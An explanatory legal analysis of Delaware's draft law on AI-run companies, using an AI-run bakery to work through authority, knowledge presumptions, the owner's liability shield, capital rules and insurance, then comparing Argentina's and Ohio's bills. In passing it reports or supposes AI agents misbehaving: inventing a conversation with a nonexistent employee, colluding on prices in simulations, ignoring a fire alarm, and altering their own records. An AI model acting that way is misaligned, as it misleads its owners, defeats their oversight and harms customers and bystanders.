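Most banks ask for this tax number before they open a business account, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Banks must also identify the people who ultimately own or control a company, known as its beneficial owners. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements* describes these as "natural persons", meaning humans. The US Treasury relaxed the rule on 13 February 2026, so banks no longer have to repeat the check for every new account. They must still do it when a company first opens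 an account or when they have reason to doubt its earlier information, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). A new AIC would normally be opening its first account.

The draft requires every AIC to hold a minimum amount in cash or short-term securities, and its definition of cash does not mention digital currencies. An AIC would find it hard to meet this requirement without an account at a bank or broker, even if it took payment only in stablecoins, as Mark Cuban suggested.

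### What the owner still decides

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* described the AIC as an entity "with no human in charge". That is roughly true of the bakery's daily work, but the owner would keep the powers that matter most in a dispute with the agent.

| Decision | Who makes it under the draft |
|---|---|
| Buying flour, setting prices, choosing customers | AI agent |
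| Paying profits to the owner | AI agent or owner |
| Changing the statement of purpose | Owner |
| Retraining or altering the agent | Owner |
| Naming a new agent when the AIC has none | Owner |
| Suing in the AIC's name | Owner |
| Closing the company | Owner |

Under section 81-702, "only the member" may start and maintain a lawsuit in the AIC's name. If a café did not pay for its bread, the agent could send reminders, but the owner would have to decide whether to sue. The section does not cover defending a lawsuit, so the agent could perhaps hire a lawyer for that. The plan's supporters have described the rule on suing differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file lawsuits.

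The operating agreement must summarise the AI agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The owner may alter the agent without amending the agreement, unless the change would make the summary wrong. The requirement assumes that the owner knows how the developer trained the agent. A baker who rented a commercial model would know little about its training, because developers publish only some of the details, and the developer might replace the model several times a year. The draft sets no minimum level of detail, so the easiest solution would be a summary too vague to become wrong, such as "a language model that can send email and make payments".

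The agreement binds the agent, the owner and the AIC, but only the owner and the AIC may enforce it, so the agent gets no contractual rights. The draft also says the owner owes the AIC the duties of loyalty and care that a human manager would ordinarily owe. It does not expressly put those duties on the agent, which has no money of its own to pay damages for breaching them.

The proposal is less clear about how closely the owner may supervise. The agreement can't take management away from the agent, but the agent must follow the agreement, so a rule requiring the owner's approval for purchases above $5,000 would probably be valid. A rule requiring approval for every purchase might not be, because an AI agent is defined as working "without routine human supervision", and software that waited for permission each time might no longer qualify. The AIC could then legally have no manager, which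 is a ground for a court to dissolve it. The drafters probably did not intend to discourage supervision, and they could avoid doing so by stating that human approval does not disqualify an agent.

### A signed record of every action

The agent must document "any action" it takes in a signed record. An electronic signature is enough, so the agent could attach one automatically. The rule's literal wording covers every email and price check as well as every contract. That would exhaust a human manager, but software can do it easily. The owner must keep signed records too, so an owner who told the agent to stop buying rye would have to write that down. In a later dispute, these records could show whether the human or the software made a decision.

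A signed record can still be false. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, reported a conversation with an employee who did not exist. Under the draft, it would have had to sign a record of that conversation. An automatic log of the model's inputs and outputs would be better evidence, because the model does not write it. Participants in the test must keep those inputs and outputs, but Chapter 81 does not require this of AICs outside the test and sets no period for keeping the signed records.

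### When the agent's signature binds the company

Section 81-301, on management, makes the manager an agent of the AIC and requires it to follow the operating agreement and record its actions. The Innovation Attorney claimed in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that a contract would bind the AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority, but the section contains no such condition. An agent that failed to record a flour order would break the rules, which could get the owner expelled from the test, but the draft does not make the order invalid.

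The claim fits Norm Ai's products better than it fits the draft. Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership behind the AIC, translates a client's limits on authority into software that checks each action, and lawyers review important transactions. An AIC with such a system would have better evidence in a dispute. But The Innovation Attorney acknowledged that if the checks failed, the AIC would probably still owe a supplier who had no way of knowing about the limit.

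That is the ordinary rule of apparent authority. Under it, the bakery would probably have to pay a mill for $3,000 of flour despite a $1,000 cap in its operating agreement, if the mill had never seen the agreement. A customer who tricked the agent into selling a week's bread for a dollar would have a weaker case, because the customer could hardly have believed that the bakery had approved the sale.

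The draft also changes the ordinary rule in the AIC's favour. Outsiders "are deemed to know" everything in its public filings, and everything in the operating agreement if they received a copy, whether or not they read either. So if the bakery had emailed the agreement to the mill, the law would treat the mill as knowing about the $1,000 cap, and the AIC might not be bound by the order. An agent could easily attach a 40-page agreement to its first message to every supplier.

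The seller of a truckload of copper would be even worse off. The seller would be deemed to know that the AIC only bakes bread, and the AIC has no power to act outside its stated business. Delaware's corporation statute largely prevents corporations from escaping contracts by arguing that they lacked the power to make them, but the draft has no similar clause for AICs. A court would probably make the bakery return the copper, but the seller might lose the profit on the sale.

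A supplier that received a large order from the agent could not rely on the agent's own claim to have authority, because under agency law authority has to come from the principal. The supplier would be safer asking the member representative to confirm the order. If many suppliers did that, the owner would spend much of the day approving the agent's purchases.

### What the company is presumed to know

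Section 81-103 presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent human could reasonably have foreseen.

Fraud law shows why some rule of this kind is necessary. Fraud is, roughly, knowingly making a false statement to get someone else to rely on it. Suppose a café asks whether the bakery's rye loaf contains nuts. The agent replies that it does not, although its stock records list almond flour, and the café has to throw away 200 sandwiches. If a human manager had written the reply, the café could prove knowledge by showing that the manager had ordered the almond flour. The AIC's lawyers might argue that software doesn't know or intend anything. The owner never saw the message, and the model's developer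 has never heard of the bakery, so on that argument nobody committed fraud. Under section 81-103, a court would presume that the AIC knew about the almonds and intended the café to rely on its answer.

Contracts raise the same problem. A buyer who knows that a seller has made a serious pricing mistake generally can't take advantage of it. If a mill accidentally offered flour at $3 a sack instead of $30, and the agent had paid $30 the previous month, the AIC would be presumed to have noticed the mistake.

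In these examples the fact is in the company's own records, but the clause also covers facts from the agent's training, which for a language model may include a large part of the public internet. Suppose the agent buys a second-hand oven that leaks gas, and an obscure technical bulletin from 2011 warned about that model. Few human bakers would have known. If the bulletin was in the training data and the agent could recall it, the AIC would be presumed to know about the leak. The words "can derive" also cover conclusions that the agent could have reached but never did.

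An agent often fails to use information that its model could supply. The two agents running Anthropic's shop were ready to sign the illegal onion contract, although the law against it is easy to find online and was probably in their model's training data. A rule that treated the agents as knowing the law would give owners a reason to add better checks. But it could also give owners a reason to choose a less capable model, which would be presumed to know less because it can derive fewer facts.

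The AIC may be able to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the same model could not produce the fact when asked. The question would have to be neutral, because asking "Does this oven leak gas?" would give the model a hint that the agent never had. The test would also require access to the old model, which the developer might have withdrawn. The draft is inconsistent about whether rebuttal is possible. One subsection says the AIC is "presumed" to know such facts, which normally allows contrary evidence, but another describes them as facts a person is "deemed" to know, which normally does not.

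The clause could also hurt an AIC that was defrauded. A supplier that lied to the bakery about its finances might argue that the bakery could not have been deceived, because the agent's training data included news of the supplier's bankruptcy and the bakery therefore knew the truth. Section 81-103 does not limit the presumption to claims against the AIC, though legislators could add that limit in one sentence.

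The presumption of intent is almost as broad. Suppose the agent leaves sesame off an ingredients list by mistake, and a customer has an allergic reaction. With a human manager, this would normally count as carelessness. A prudent person could have foreseen the reaction, so the draft presumes that the agent intended it. The AIC could try to show that the omission was an error, but if it failed, its insurer might refuse to pay, since liability policies commonly exclude intended harm. A narrower rule could presume that the agent meant to send the list and meant customers to rely on it, but not that it meant to injure them.

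Both presumptions apply to the agent, and the one about knowledge also names the AIC. Neither names the owner, so an owner who had never heard of the almond flour would not be presumed to know about it.

### Losing the agent, paying the tax and closing down

A developer might withdraw the model that runs the bakery, or the owner might switch it off after a serious mistake. The owner then has 30 days to name another AI agent and must run the business in the meantime. If the owner is a company, one of its people would have to do the work. The signed records would also be useful here, because an owner who had left everything to the software might not know which mill was due to deliver on Monday. The draft sets no minimum standard for the replacement, although the committee could impose one during the test.

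A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General may ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 continuous days. The court may also dissolve an AIC for holding too little money, acting outside its stated purpose or breaking the law, or the court may choose a milder remedy. The owner can close the AIC at any time without going to court.

Every AIC, whatever its size, owes a tax of $1,000 each 1 June, starting the year after it forms. This is slightly more than Delaware now earns from the average registered business. An AIC that formed in February 2028 and closed in February 2030 would pay at least $2,000, because it must pay the full tax for its last calendar year before it can file the papers that end its existence. The draft classifies the AIC as a partnership for state tax purposes, which is odd for a company with one owner. The likely aim is to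 tax the profits as the owner's income.

An AIC that doesn't pay its tax loses its good standing, so it cannot sue in Delaware's courts, though it can still defend itself and its contracts remain valid. The Attorney General may ask for an order to stop it from doing business. After three years of unpaid tax, the Secretary of State must cancel its certificate. These rules are useful for clearing away ordinary companies that their owners have forgotten. They would work less well for an AIC, because its agent could keep paying the tax from the company's account long after the owner had forgotten about it.

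A dissolved AIC may continue trading for a reasonable time if that gets a better price for its assets. The owner must make sure it pays its debts before taking what is left. The AIC may write to people with known claims and give them a deadline of at least 120 days to reply. Claims that arrive after the deadline fail. If the AIC rejects a claim that arrived on time, the claimant has 90 days to sue. For everyone else, it may publish a notice in a Delaware newspaper, which starts the three-year limit on lawsuits. It only has to publish the notice once, so a café in Ohio with a claim against the bakery could easily miss it.

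## Who would pay when an AI-run company causes harm

Suppose the bakery's AI agent ignores a fault alarm and keeps the ovens on all night to finish a large order. A fire starts and badly injures the tenant of the flat upstairs, who has never bought anything from the bakery. A court values the injury at $2 million. The AIC owes the money because the agent was managing its business, but the company has only $150,000 in the bank. A few clauses of the Delaware House of Representatives draft determine whether the tenant can collect the rest from the AIC's owner, and those clauses seem to contradict each other.

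### The shield and its exceptions

Section 81-303 starts by giving an AIC's member the same protection as the owner of an ordinary LLC. The AIC alone owes its debts, and the member is not liable for them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". Sloppy paperwork alone does not remove this protection.

A claimant might still try to hold the owner liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument (a form of veil piercing) or that it acted as the owner's legal agent, which would make the owner responsible for what it did. The agency argument could be unusually strong because the owner of an AIC chooses the software and can retrain it. The draft blocks both arguments if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it did the harm. If the AIC had too little money at that point, the owner is not automatically liable, but the claimant can use both arguments and may win.

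An owner who uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law" is liable even if the AIC has enough money to cover the harm. The draft defines "willful" to include a violation by someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, though lawyers often use the word to mean deliberate. An owner who told the agent to use a banned additive could therefore be liable without having heard of the ban.

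The claimant must still show that the owner "used" the AIC to break the law. Suppose the owner tells the agent only to raise profits, and the agent fixes prices with a rival bakery, as some models did in Andon Labs' simulations. The claimant would struggle to show that the owner used the company to fix prices. The claimant would have a much better case if the agent had reported the deal and the owner had let it continue.

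The last exception covers an owner who "caused or allowed" business outside the statement of purpose and knew, or should have known, that it was outside. If the bakery's agent began trading copper and the purchases appeared on the bakery's bank statements, an owner who never opened the statements could still be liable. The draft does not specify which debts the owner would owe. Making the owner pay for the copper losses seems fair, but the wording might also cover an unrelated flour bill.

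These exceptions give owners a reason to read the agent's records. The Innovation Attorney asks whether the activity log could be used as evidence to defeat the liability shield. It probably could, for example if the log showed that the agent had reported the copper trades every week for three months.

As in an LLC, the owner also remains liable for their own conduct. If the owner had disconnected the fire alarm, or had watched the agent ignore three earlier faults and done nothing, the tenant could sue the owner for carelessness, however much money the AIC had.

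### How much money is enough

To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must meet all five parts of a test:

1. It can continue as a going concern, meaning it can stay in business for the foreseeable future.
2. It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets are greater than its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. The liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on an uncertain event such as the result of a lawsuit.
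5. Its cash and short-term securities are at least equal to the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum. The draft gives no figure, range or factors to consider, so it is unclear whether a seller of e-books would need as much as a chemical plant. The Secretary also runs the programme and hopes that AICs will bring in revenue for the state, which is a reason to set the minimum low. A high minimum would keep out small firms, because owners must make their initial contribution in cash or short-term securities. If the minimum were $100,000, a bakery with $400,000 of ovens and $90,000 in the bank would not meet it.

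The shield depends on the company's finances at the time of the harmful act. A company holding exactly the minimum in cash would fall below it with its next purchase, so the protection could lapse one day and return the next, when a customer paid a bill. Software could easily monitor the balance and warn the owner. A claimant would have more trouble, since proving that the company was short of money on a particular day might require its accounts for that day. The draft does not specify which side has to prove whether the company met the minimum.

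The two parts that use the minimum amount are mostly arithmetic, but whether a company has "sufficient capital" for its business is a matter of judgement. The tenant's lawyers would argue that $150,000 was not sufficient for a company that runs ovens under a bedroom. If a judge agreed, the owner would lose the protection against the instrument and agency arguments. The test would therefore give owners less certainty than its figures suggest.

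The same test limits how much profit the owner can take out. An AIC with $150,000 in cash, no debts and a $100,000 minimum could pay its owner just under $50,000. If it paid out more, an owner who knew the payment broke the rule would have to return the excess. But the AIC could lawfully pay out $49,000 the day before the fire, which would leave $101,000 for the tenant.

### The $2 million injury, worked through

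Suppose the bakery has a minimum capital amount of $100,000, cash of $150,000, no other assets, no debts and no insurance. Before the fire, its $150,000 in assets exceeds its liabilities plus the minimum ($0 + $100,000), and it holds more than enough cash. If a court also finds that it passed the other three parts of the test, the shield was in force when the agent ignored the alarm.

If the bakery were an ordinary LLC, the tenant would get $150,000 of the $2 million. The tenant could get more from the owner only by piercing the veil or proving that the owner had been careless.

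The owner of an AIC has a further duty. Under section 81-402, the member must make more contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403, the member owes those contributions to the AIC, and a creditor may enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf. After the fire, the AIC owes $2 million, so to pass the test again it needs assets of more than:

$2,000,000 + $100,000 = $2,100,000

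The AIC has $150,000, so its owner would have to add slightly more than $1,950,000 for it to pay the tenant in full and still hold its $100,000 minimum. On this literal reading, the AIC's owner would pay about $1.95 million, while an LLC's owner in the same case would lose only what was already in the company.

The duty could arise long before a verdict, because the test counts contingent liabilities. The draft does not prescribe a method for valuing a disputed claim, but one way is to multiply the amount claimed by the chance of losing. Under that method, if the AIC had a 25 percent chance of losing the tenant's lawsuit, the claim would count as $500,000, and the owner would have to add about $450,000 ($500,000 + $100,000 − $150,000).

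### Does the duty to add money undo the shield?

Read literally, the owner's duty to contribute removes most of the liability shield, because every debt that the AIC cannot cover increases the amount owed, whether the debt comes from a fire or from months of poor sales. An owner who wanted protection from the company's debts would do better with an LLC.

The owner's lawyers would have good arguments against that reading. Under Section 81-303, the member does not owe the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", which seems to rule out this kind of payment. The wording closely follows the Uniform Law Commission's model LLC statute, which has no general duty to top up a company's capital. The drafters may have added the duty without noticing the conflict.

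Other parts of the draft also fit badly with an unlimited duty. If the owner had to cover the loss afterwards anyway, there would be little reason to ask whether the AIC had enough money at the time of the fire. It would also be odd to make owners return improper profits only if they knew about the breach, when they would have to replenish the company's funds whether they knew or not. Once an AIC dissolves, section 81-604 limits what its owner must pay on remaining claims to the assets the owner received after the dissolution, so an owner might close the AIC after the fire and rely on that limit.

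The tenant's lawyers could answer that courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one, and that the drafters must have let creditors enforce the duty for a reason. They could add that closing the AIC does not cancel a contribution the owner already owes. On that view, the unpaid $1.95 million is one of the AIC's assets, and the tenant can claim it.

Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, plainly intended the shield to work, since he told Spotlight Delaware that the bill sought to protect owners from liability for the AI's actions. But a newspaper interview is weak evidence of what legislators would intend by passing the bill, and the bill's official synopsis does not mention liability. TechSpot reported that James Comer requested documents from the governor in October, and these may show whether anyone discussed the conflict.

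A judge might compromise and rule that the owner must replace money lost in ordinary trading or close the company, but doesn't have to pay for a catastrophe. That would be a sensible policy, but the draft doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of loss.

Jenkins (2026) reported in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”* that the law professor Ann Lipton questioned whether the new entity would provide the intended protection. Jenkins raised a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Both objections are reasonable because the draft could be as generous to owners as LLC law, or much harsher. Legislators could settle this in a sentence, but they would first have to decide who should bear very large losses.

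### When the owner is an empty company

The duty to add money is worth only as much as the owner can pay. During the test, every AIC's owner must be an entity, but that entity could be an LLC the baker formed a week earlier. Suppose the LLC has $20,000 apart from its interest in the AIC. The tenant could win an order for $1.95 million against it but collect only $20,000, bringing the tenant's total to $170,000. The LLC's own liability shield would protect the baker unless the tenant could pierce it under the ordinary rules.

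The draft deals with this problem only at the start, when an applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized and that the AIC will be too. The draft does not expressly require the applicant to keep its own money after that, so the baker could take most of it out, within the limits of LLC law. The Sandbox Committee could prevent this by making the owner hold a fixed sum throughout the test, or by requiring a guarantee from whoever controls the owner.

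An owner might also try to escape liability by selling the AIC after an accident. A buyer "becomes liable for all obligations" of the seller, but the draft does not make clear whether the seller also remains liable. If the seller does not, the baker's LLC could transfer the AIC to a company with no assets right after the fire. Laws against transfers that cheat creditors would probably help the tenant, but using them would require another lawsuit.

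The duty, read literally, would therefore fall hardest on people who owned an AIC directly, which Chapter 81 would allow outside the test, and on companies with plenty of money. Owners with good lawyers, including the large technology firms that Delaware hopes to attract, could largely avoid it.

The tenant might not receive even the AIC's full $150,000. The state's $1,000 annual tax has first priority if the AIC is insolvent. The AIC may also advance the owner's legal costs if the owner promises to repay any money it turns out not to be entitled to. If the tenant sued the owner too and the AIC advanced $60,000 for the owner's lawyers, only $90,000 would be left while the case continued.

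### Bruner's and Hoffman's objections

WHYY reported opposing views from two law professors in September 2026. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia said there was "no overarching regulatory plan here for dealing with the fallout" from AI-run companies, and questioned whether Delaware should push ahead. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, argued that it would be "irresponsible to ignore this" because Delaware is the leading place to form companies.

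Cunningham gave a good reason to study AI-run companies, but Bruner was asking what would happen after one did serious damage. A stronger reply is that the sandbox is itself a plan, since the state would choose the companies, could stop them quickly and would make them hold some money. Those measures could make accidents fewer and smaller, but they would do little for the tenant, because the draft has no compensation fund and does not require insurance.

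WHYY also quoted David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania, who had told Bloomberg Law in July that the plan looked like "a solution in search of a problem". He worried about "outsourcing liability". In the same article, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez denied that officials were trying to shield anyone from liability. She said they wanted to define who is liable when there is wrongdoing or "psychopathic behavior".

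Her denial is hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's view that the shield is the incentive to take part, or with the draft's requirement that an AIC tell its counterparties about its "protections or liability shields". But defining who is liable has some value. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay argued in their *Fortune* article, also published by Norm Ai (2026), that giving an AI system a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". That would help people harmed by an agent whose operator was anonymous.

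In the bakery example, though, the tenant could sue the baker if the baker used the same agent without forming a company, and the baker might have assets such as a house. The AIC would replace the baker as the defendant with a company that has $150,000. An ordinary LLC would also replace the baker, so Hoffman's worry about outsourcing liability is partly an objection to limited liability in general.

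Having software as the manager makes that problem worse in one respect. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that limited liability already creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss, and that a corporate-style shield for AI would add to it. The article is about making AI systems legal persons, which Delaware does not propose, but its warning that people could "hide behind synthetic fronts" also applies to an AIC. A human manager who ignored a fire alarm could lose their savings or go to prison, but, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) puts it, "you cannot put an AI system in jail". If neither the manager nor the owner has much to lose, nobody in the business has a strong financial reason to leave the ovens off.

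### Customers get a warning, but the neighbours do not

A café that buys bread from an AIC under test learns about the liability shield before it buys, so it can ask the owner for a guarantee, go to another bakery or accept the risk in return for cheaper bread. The tenant above the bakery gets no warning, and even with one could do little except move out.

The committee's approval standard has the same gap, because it requires protection only for counterparties. That priority is backwards if the aim is to protect the people least able to protect themselves, since the counterparties are all companies or other organisations, while a third party could be a child walking past the bakery.

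The tenant's lawyers could argue that, during the test, the shield covers business deals and not injuries to strangers. The required disclosure describes the owner and the AIC as having their protections "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation", and the tenant made no transaction with the bakery. Chapter 81, which contains the shield, is also "subject in all respects" to the chapter on the test, under which an applicant is not immune from civil damages.

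A judge would probably reject the argument, because the phrase only describes what an AIC must tell its counterparties, and section 81-303 makes no such distinction. But legislators could choose to adopt the distinction. Cafés and flour mills would still deal with a company whose owner had limited liability, and they could set their terms accordingly. Owners would pay for injuries to people who had no chance to set terms. Some applicants would stay away, and others would buy insurance, as the state should want them to.

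The distinction also affects which court hears the case. The Court of Chancery, which has no juries, hears every dispute "arising out of or in connection with a transaction" under test. The tenant's claim seems to fall outside this, so an ordinary court could hear it with a jury. But the AIC might argue that the fire was connected with the bread order the agent was trying to finish.

If AICs later operated across the country, some injured people would sue in their home states. Courts there would normally apply Delaware law to the owner's liability, but The Innovation Attorney reports that scholars have begun to ask whether courts would do so when no human makes the company's decisions. An Ohio judge, for example, might be reluctant to limit an Ohio resident's recovery to $150,000 because of a Delaware experiment.

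### What the AI's developer would owe

The draft has no special rule for the company that developed the AI agent's model. If a developer owned an AIC, the shield would protect it as owner, but it would still be liable for its own conduct as developer. If the developer only sold the bakery access to a model, the tenant could sue it under ordinary law.

That lawsuit would be difficult. The tenant would have to show that the developer had been careless or that the model was defective, and that this caused the fire. The developer would point out that it sold a general-purpose model and that the baker connected it to an oven. Both sides would have few court decisions to guide them. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Drexel News Blog's *When Interactions with AI cause harm, who is responsible?* (2025) that most disputes over AI-linked injuries settle before a court decides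 them.

The bakery would have its own claim against the developer, but their contract would probably limit it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the bakery paid $500 a month, the cap would be $6,000, or 0.3 percent of the tenant's loss. The cap would not bind the tenant, who never signed the contract. But unless the tenant won a separate case against the developer, the developer would avoid most of the loss, even though it is often the party best able to fix a fault in the model.

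### Compulsory insurance

The draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but does not require it, although the committee could do so during the test. Delaware already requires vehicle owners to carry insurance, so a cyclist hit by the bakery's van would get at least some compensation from the van's policy. Legislators could require every AIC to carry a similar policy for injuries to third parties.

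The table compares what the tenant would collect from the company, its owner and its insurer. It leaves out taxes, legal costs and other creditors, and assumes that the tenant cannot pierce the veil or prove that the owner was careless.

| Arrangement | Tenant collects | Tenant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC with $150,000 | $150,000 | $1,850,000 |
| AIC, if the shield overrides the duty to add money | $150,000 | $1,850,000 |
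| AIC, literal duty, owner has only $20,000 | $170,000 | $1,830,000 |
| AIC with a $1 million policy, if the shield overrides the duty | $1,150,000 | $850,000 |
| AIC, literal duty, owner can pay | $2,000,000 | $0 |

Insurance is more reliable than the duty to add money because it does not depend on the owner's wealth. It would also help the owner. If the duty applied literally, a $1 million policy covering the fire would count as an asset and reduce the owner's contribution from $1.95 million to $950,000. The insurer would have its own reason to ask, before selling the policy, whether the agent could override a fire alarm.

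Insurers have little experience of companies run by software, and they rely on accidents at different firms being largely independent. Suppose 1,000 AICs each have a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If instead every loss would come from a single fault in a model they all use, there is a 1 percent chance of 1,000 losses in the same year, costing $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

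A compulsory policy would also have to cover harm that the draft presumes the agent intended, which ordinary policies often exclude.

The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as a new challenge for another kind of insurance, which covers directors and officers against claims about how they ran a company. An AIC has no directors or officers, but its owner might want similar cover because the owner owes the AIC a duty of care. That cover would protect the owner's savings without directly helping the tenant.

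### Registering the agent and posting a bond

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes registering AI agents in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so people can find out who is responsible for it. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and some legal protections. This tier offers limited liability as a reason to register and allows veil piercing as a remedy for abuse. Full registration adds a surety bond, which pays if the responsible party does not, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read.

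Delaware and Werbach both offer limited liability, but on different conditions. Delaware would register the company and require it to hold money. A large claim could exhaust that money and everything else the company owns. The money from a bond comes from outside the company, so if the bakery had posted a $1 million bond that covered injuries to third parties, the tenant could collect $1 million even if the agent had emptied the bakery's account.

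Werbach argues that the information in the registry would let an insurance market develop without government mandates. Insurers could set prices more easily if they could look up what an agent had done before. But registration, like forming an AIC, would be voluntary, so the riskiest operators might not register. A state could close that gap by requiring a bond for dangerous work, as many states do for building contractors.

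Hadfield (2026) also argues for registering and identifying autonomous agents, as part of the legal infrastructure that other rules depend on. Registration would help the tenant less, because the tenant already knows where the bakery is and needs a source of compensation.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes that an agent's provider register specific promises about what the agent will not do. The provider of a bakery's agent, for example, might promise that the agent will never pay an unapproved supplier. Such promises suit failures that somebody can define in advance and check in the payment records, but it would be harder to write one that covered every way an agent might start a fire. The paper also warns that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records, which would undermine the signed records that Delaware's draft requires.

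## 2026: Argentina goes further, other US states move to forbid it

Every company in Delaware's test would have an owner, but a bill in Argentina would let software run a company with no shareholders. President Javier Milei's government sent the bill to Argentina's Congress in May 2026, shortly before the date on Delaware's draft bill. Meanwhile, a state legislator in Ohio was trying to ban AI managers. An AIC that did business outside Delaware might have to deal with both kinds of law.

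### A company without shareholders

Argentine law does not allow such a company. Shareholders must be people, or companies that people represent, and most companies need at least two of them, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. Milei's bill would replace the 1972 general companies law and create what The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) calls a non-human corporation. AI agents or robots would run the company, which could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

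Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* reported that Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, told senators the bill would create two kinds of company. One is an automated company, which would be a type of ordinary corporation run by software or robots. The other is a DAO, a blockchain-based organisation like those Wyoming recognised in 2021.

Argentina's bill would openly allow companies without shareholders, which Bayern tried to achieve in 2014 through a gap in American LLC law. Such a company has nobody to pay its profits to, so the software would keep or spend them. Under Delaware's draft, by contrast, an AIC dissolves when it has no member.

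The Next Web reported that even a DAO would need a human legal representative for anything that requires a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. It would also need a promoter to set up the company, and that person would have unlimited liability for its obligations "at formation".

Those last two words appear to limit the promoter's liability to debts that exist when the company forms. If a promoter sets up an automated bakery with a $50,000 loan for ovens and it fails in its first month, the lender can take the promoter's savings. If a fire three years later injures the tenant upstairs, the promoter would apparently owe nothing. A director who configured or supervised the AI system could still be liable, but the tenant would first have to identify such a director.

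### Harari, Suleyman and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing accountable humans from a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built in Jayakarta's place.

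The comparison is awkward for both men. The Dutch East India Company's history shows how much damage a company can do when the people it harms have no court that will hear them. But humans ran the company, so its history does not show that software would behave worse.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His argument is stronger against giving rights to software than against Milei's bill, which, like Delaware's AIC proposal, would give rights to a company.

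Milei answered that a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would deal with a named company instead of anonymous software. Gervais and Nay had made much the same argument in 2023. The same objection applies, because a named company can still have no money and no owner to provide more.

### The government changes its mind

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said there was no reason to think that companies run by software would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

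The debate then stalled for about seven weeks. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* on 11 August that Milei's allies had revived it despite the criticism. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026), an account of a heated exchange between the leader of the government's senators and a company-law specialist, described the automated company as still among the most disputed parts of the bill.

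On 19 August that leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced a retreat. She told the committee that somebody would have to answer for every automated company, so that responsibility would not vanish if one of them caused a disaster. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the original bill had no such requirement. This slightly overstates the change, because the original bill provided for a promoter and a legal representative, though neither would have had to supervise the software's decisions. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had decided to change the bill after objections to automated companies.

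Bullrich spoke of "physical" and "human" control, but she proposed that the board include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems. In Argentine law, a legal person is an organisation such as a company. If the final text uses her wording, a consulting firm could sit on the boards of 500 automated companies and assign one employee to all of them. The Senate would not vote before the second week of September, and the bill would then need the lower house's approval.

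The table compares the Argentine government's original bill with Delaware's draft.

| | Argentina, original bill | Delaware, draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Optional | Exactly one, a human or a Delaware entity |
| Manager | Software or robots, wholly or partly | An AI agent, with the owner filling any gap |
| Who answers for debts | The company, and the promoter for obligations at formation | The company, and the owner in some cases |
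| Duration | Permanent law | Tests of up to 24 months, under a law that expires after 36 |

Argentina's bill goes further on ownership and duration, but it is stricter about the first debts, since the founder of a Delaware AIC would not have unlimited liability for them. Both would require some competence in controlling the software. In Delaware, an applicant for the test must show that it understands what it is testing and swear that it can shut the agent down. Chapter 81, which covers the AIC itself, does not repeat those requirements, whereas Bullrich's change would be part of a permanent law.

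### Ohio's bill to ban AI managers

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 by Republican state representative Thaddeus Claggett, would forbid any kind of legal personhood for AI. It would also stop an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's officer or manager, according to *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. The bill was not yet law when NPR covered it in May 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year legislative term ends in December.

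Claggett wants to prevent people and companies from shifting blame onto AI, and he believes that only humans can bear moral guilt. "It is the human responsible before the court," he told NPR.

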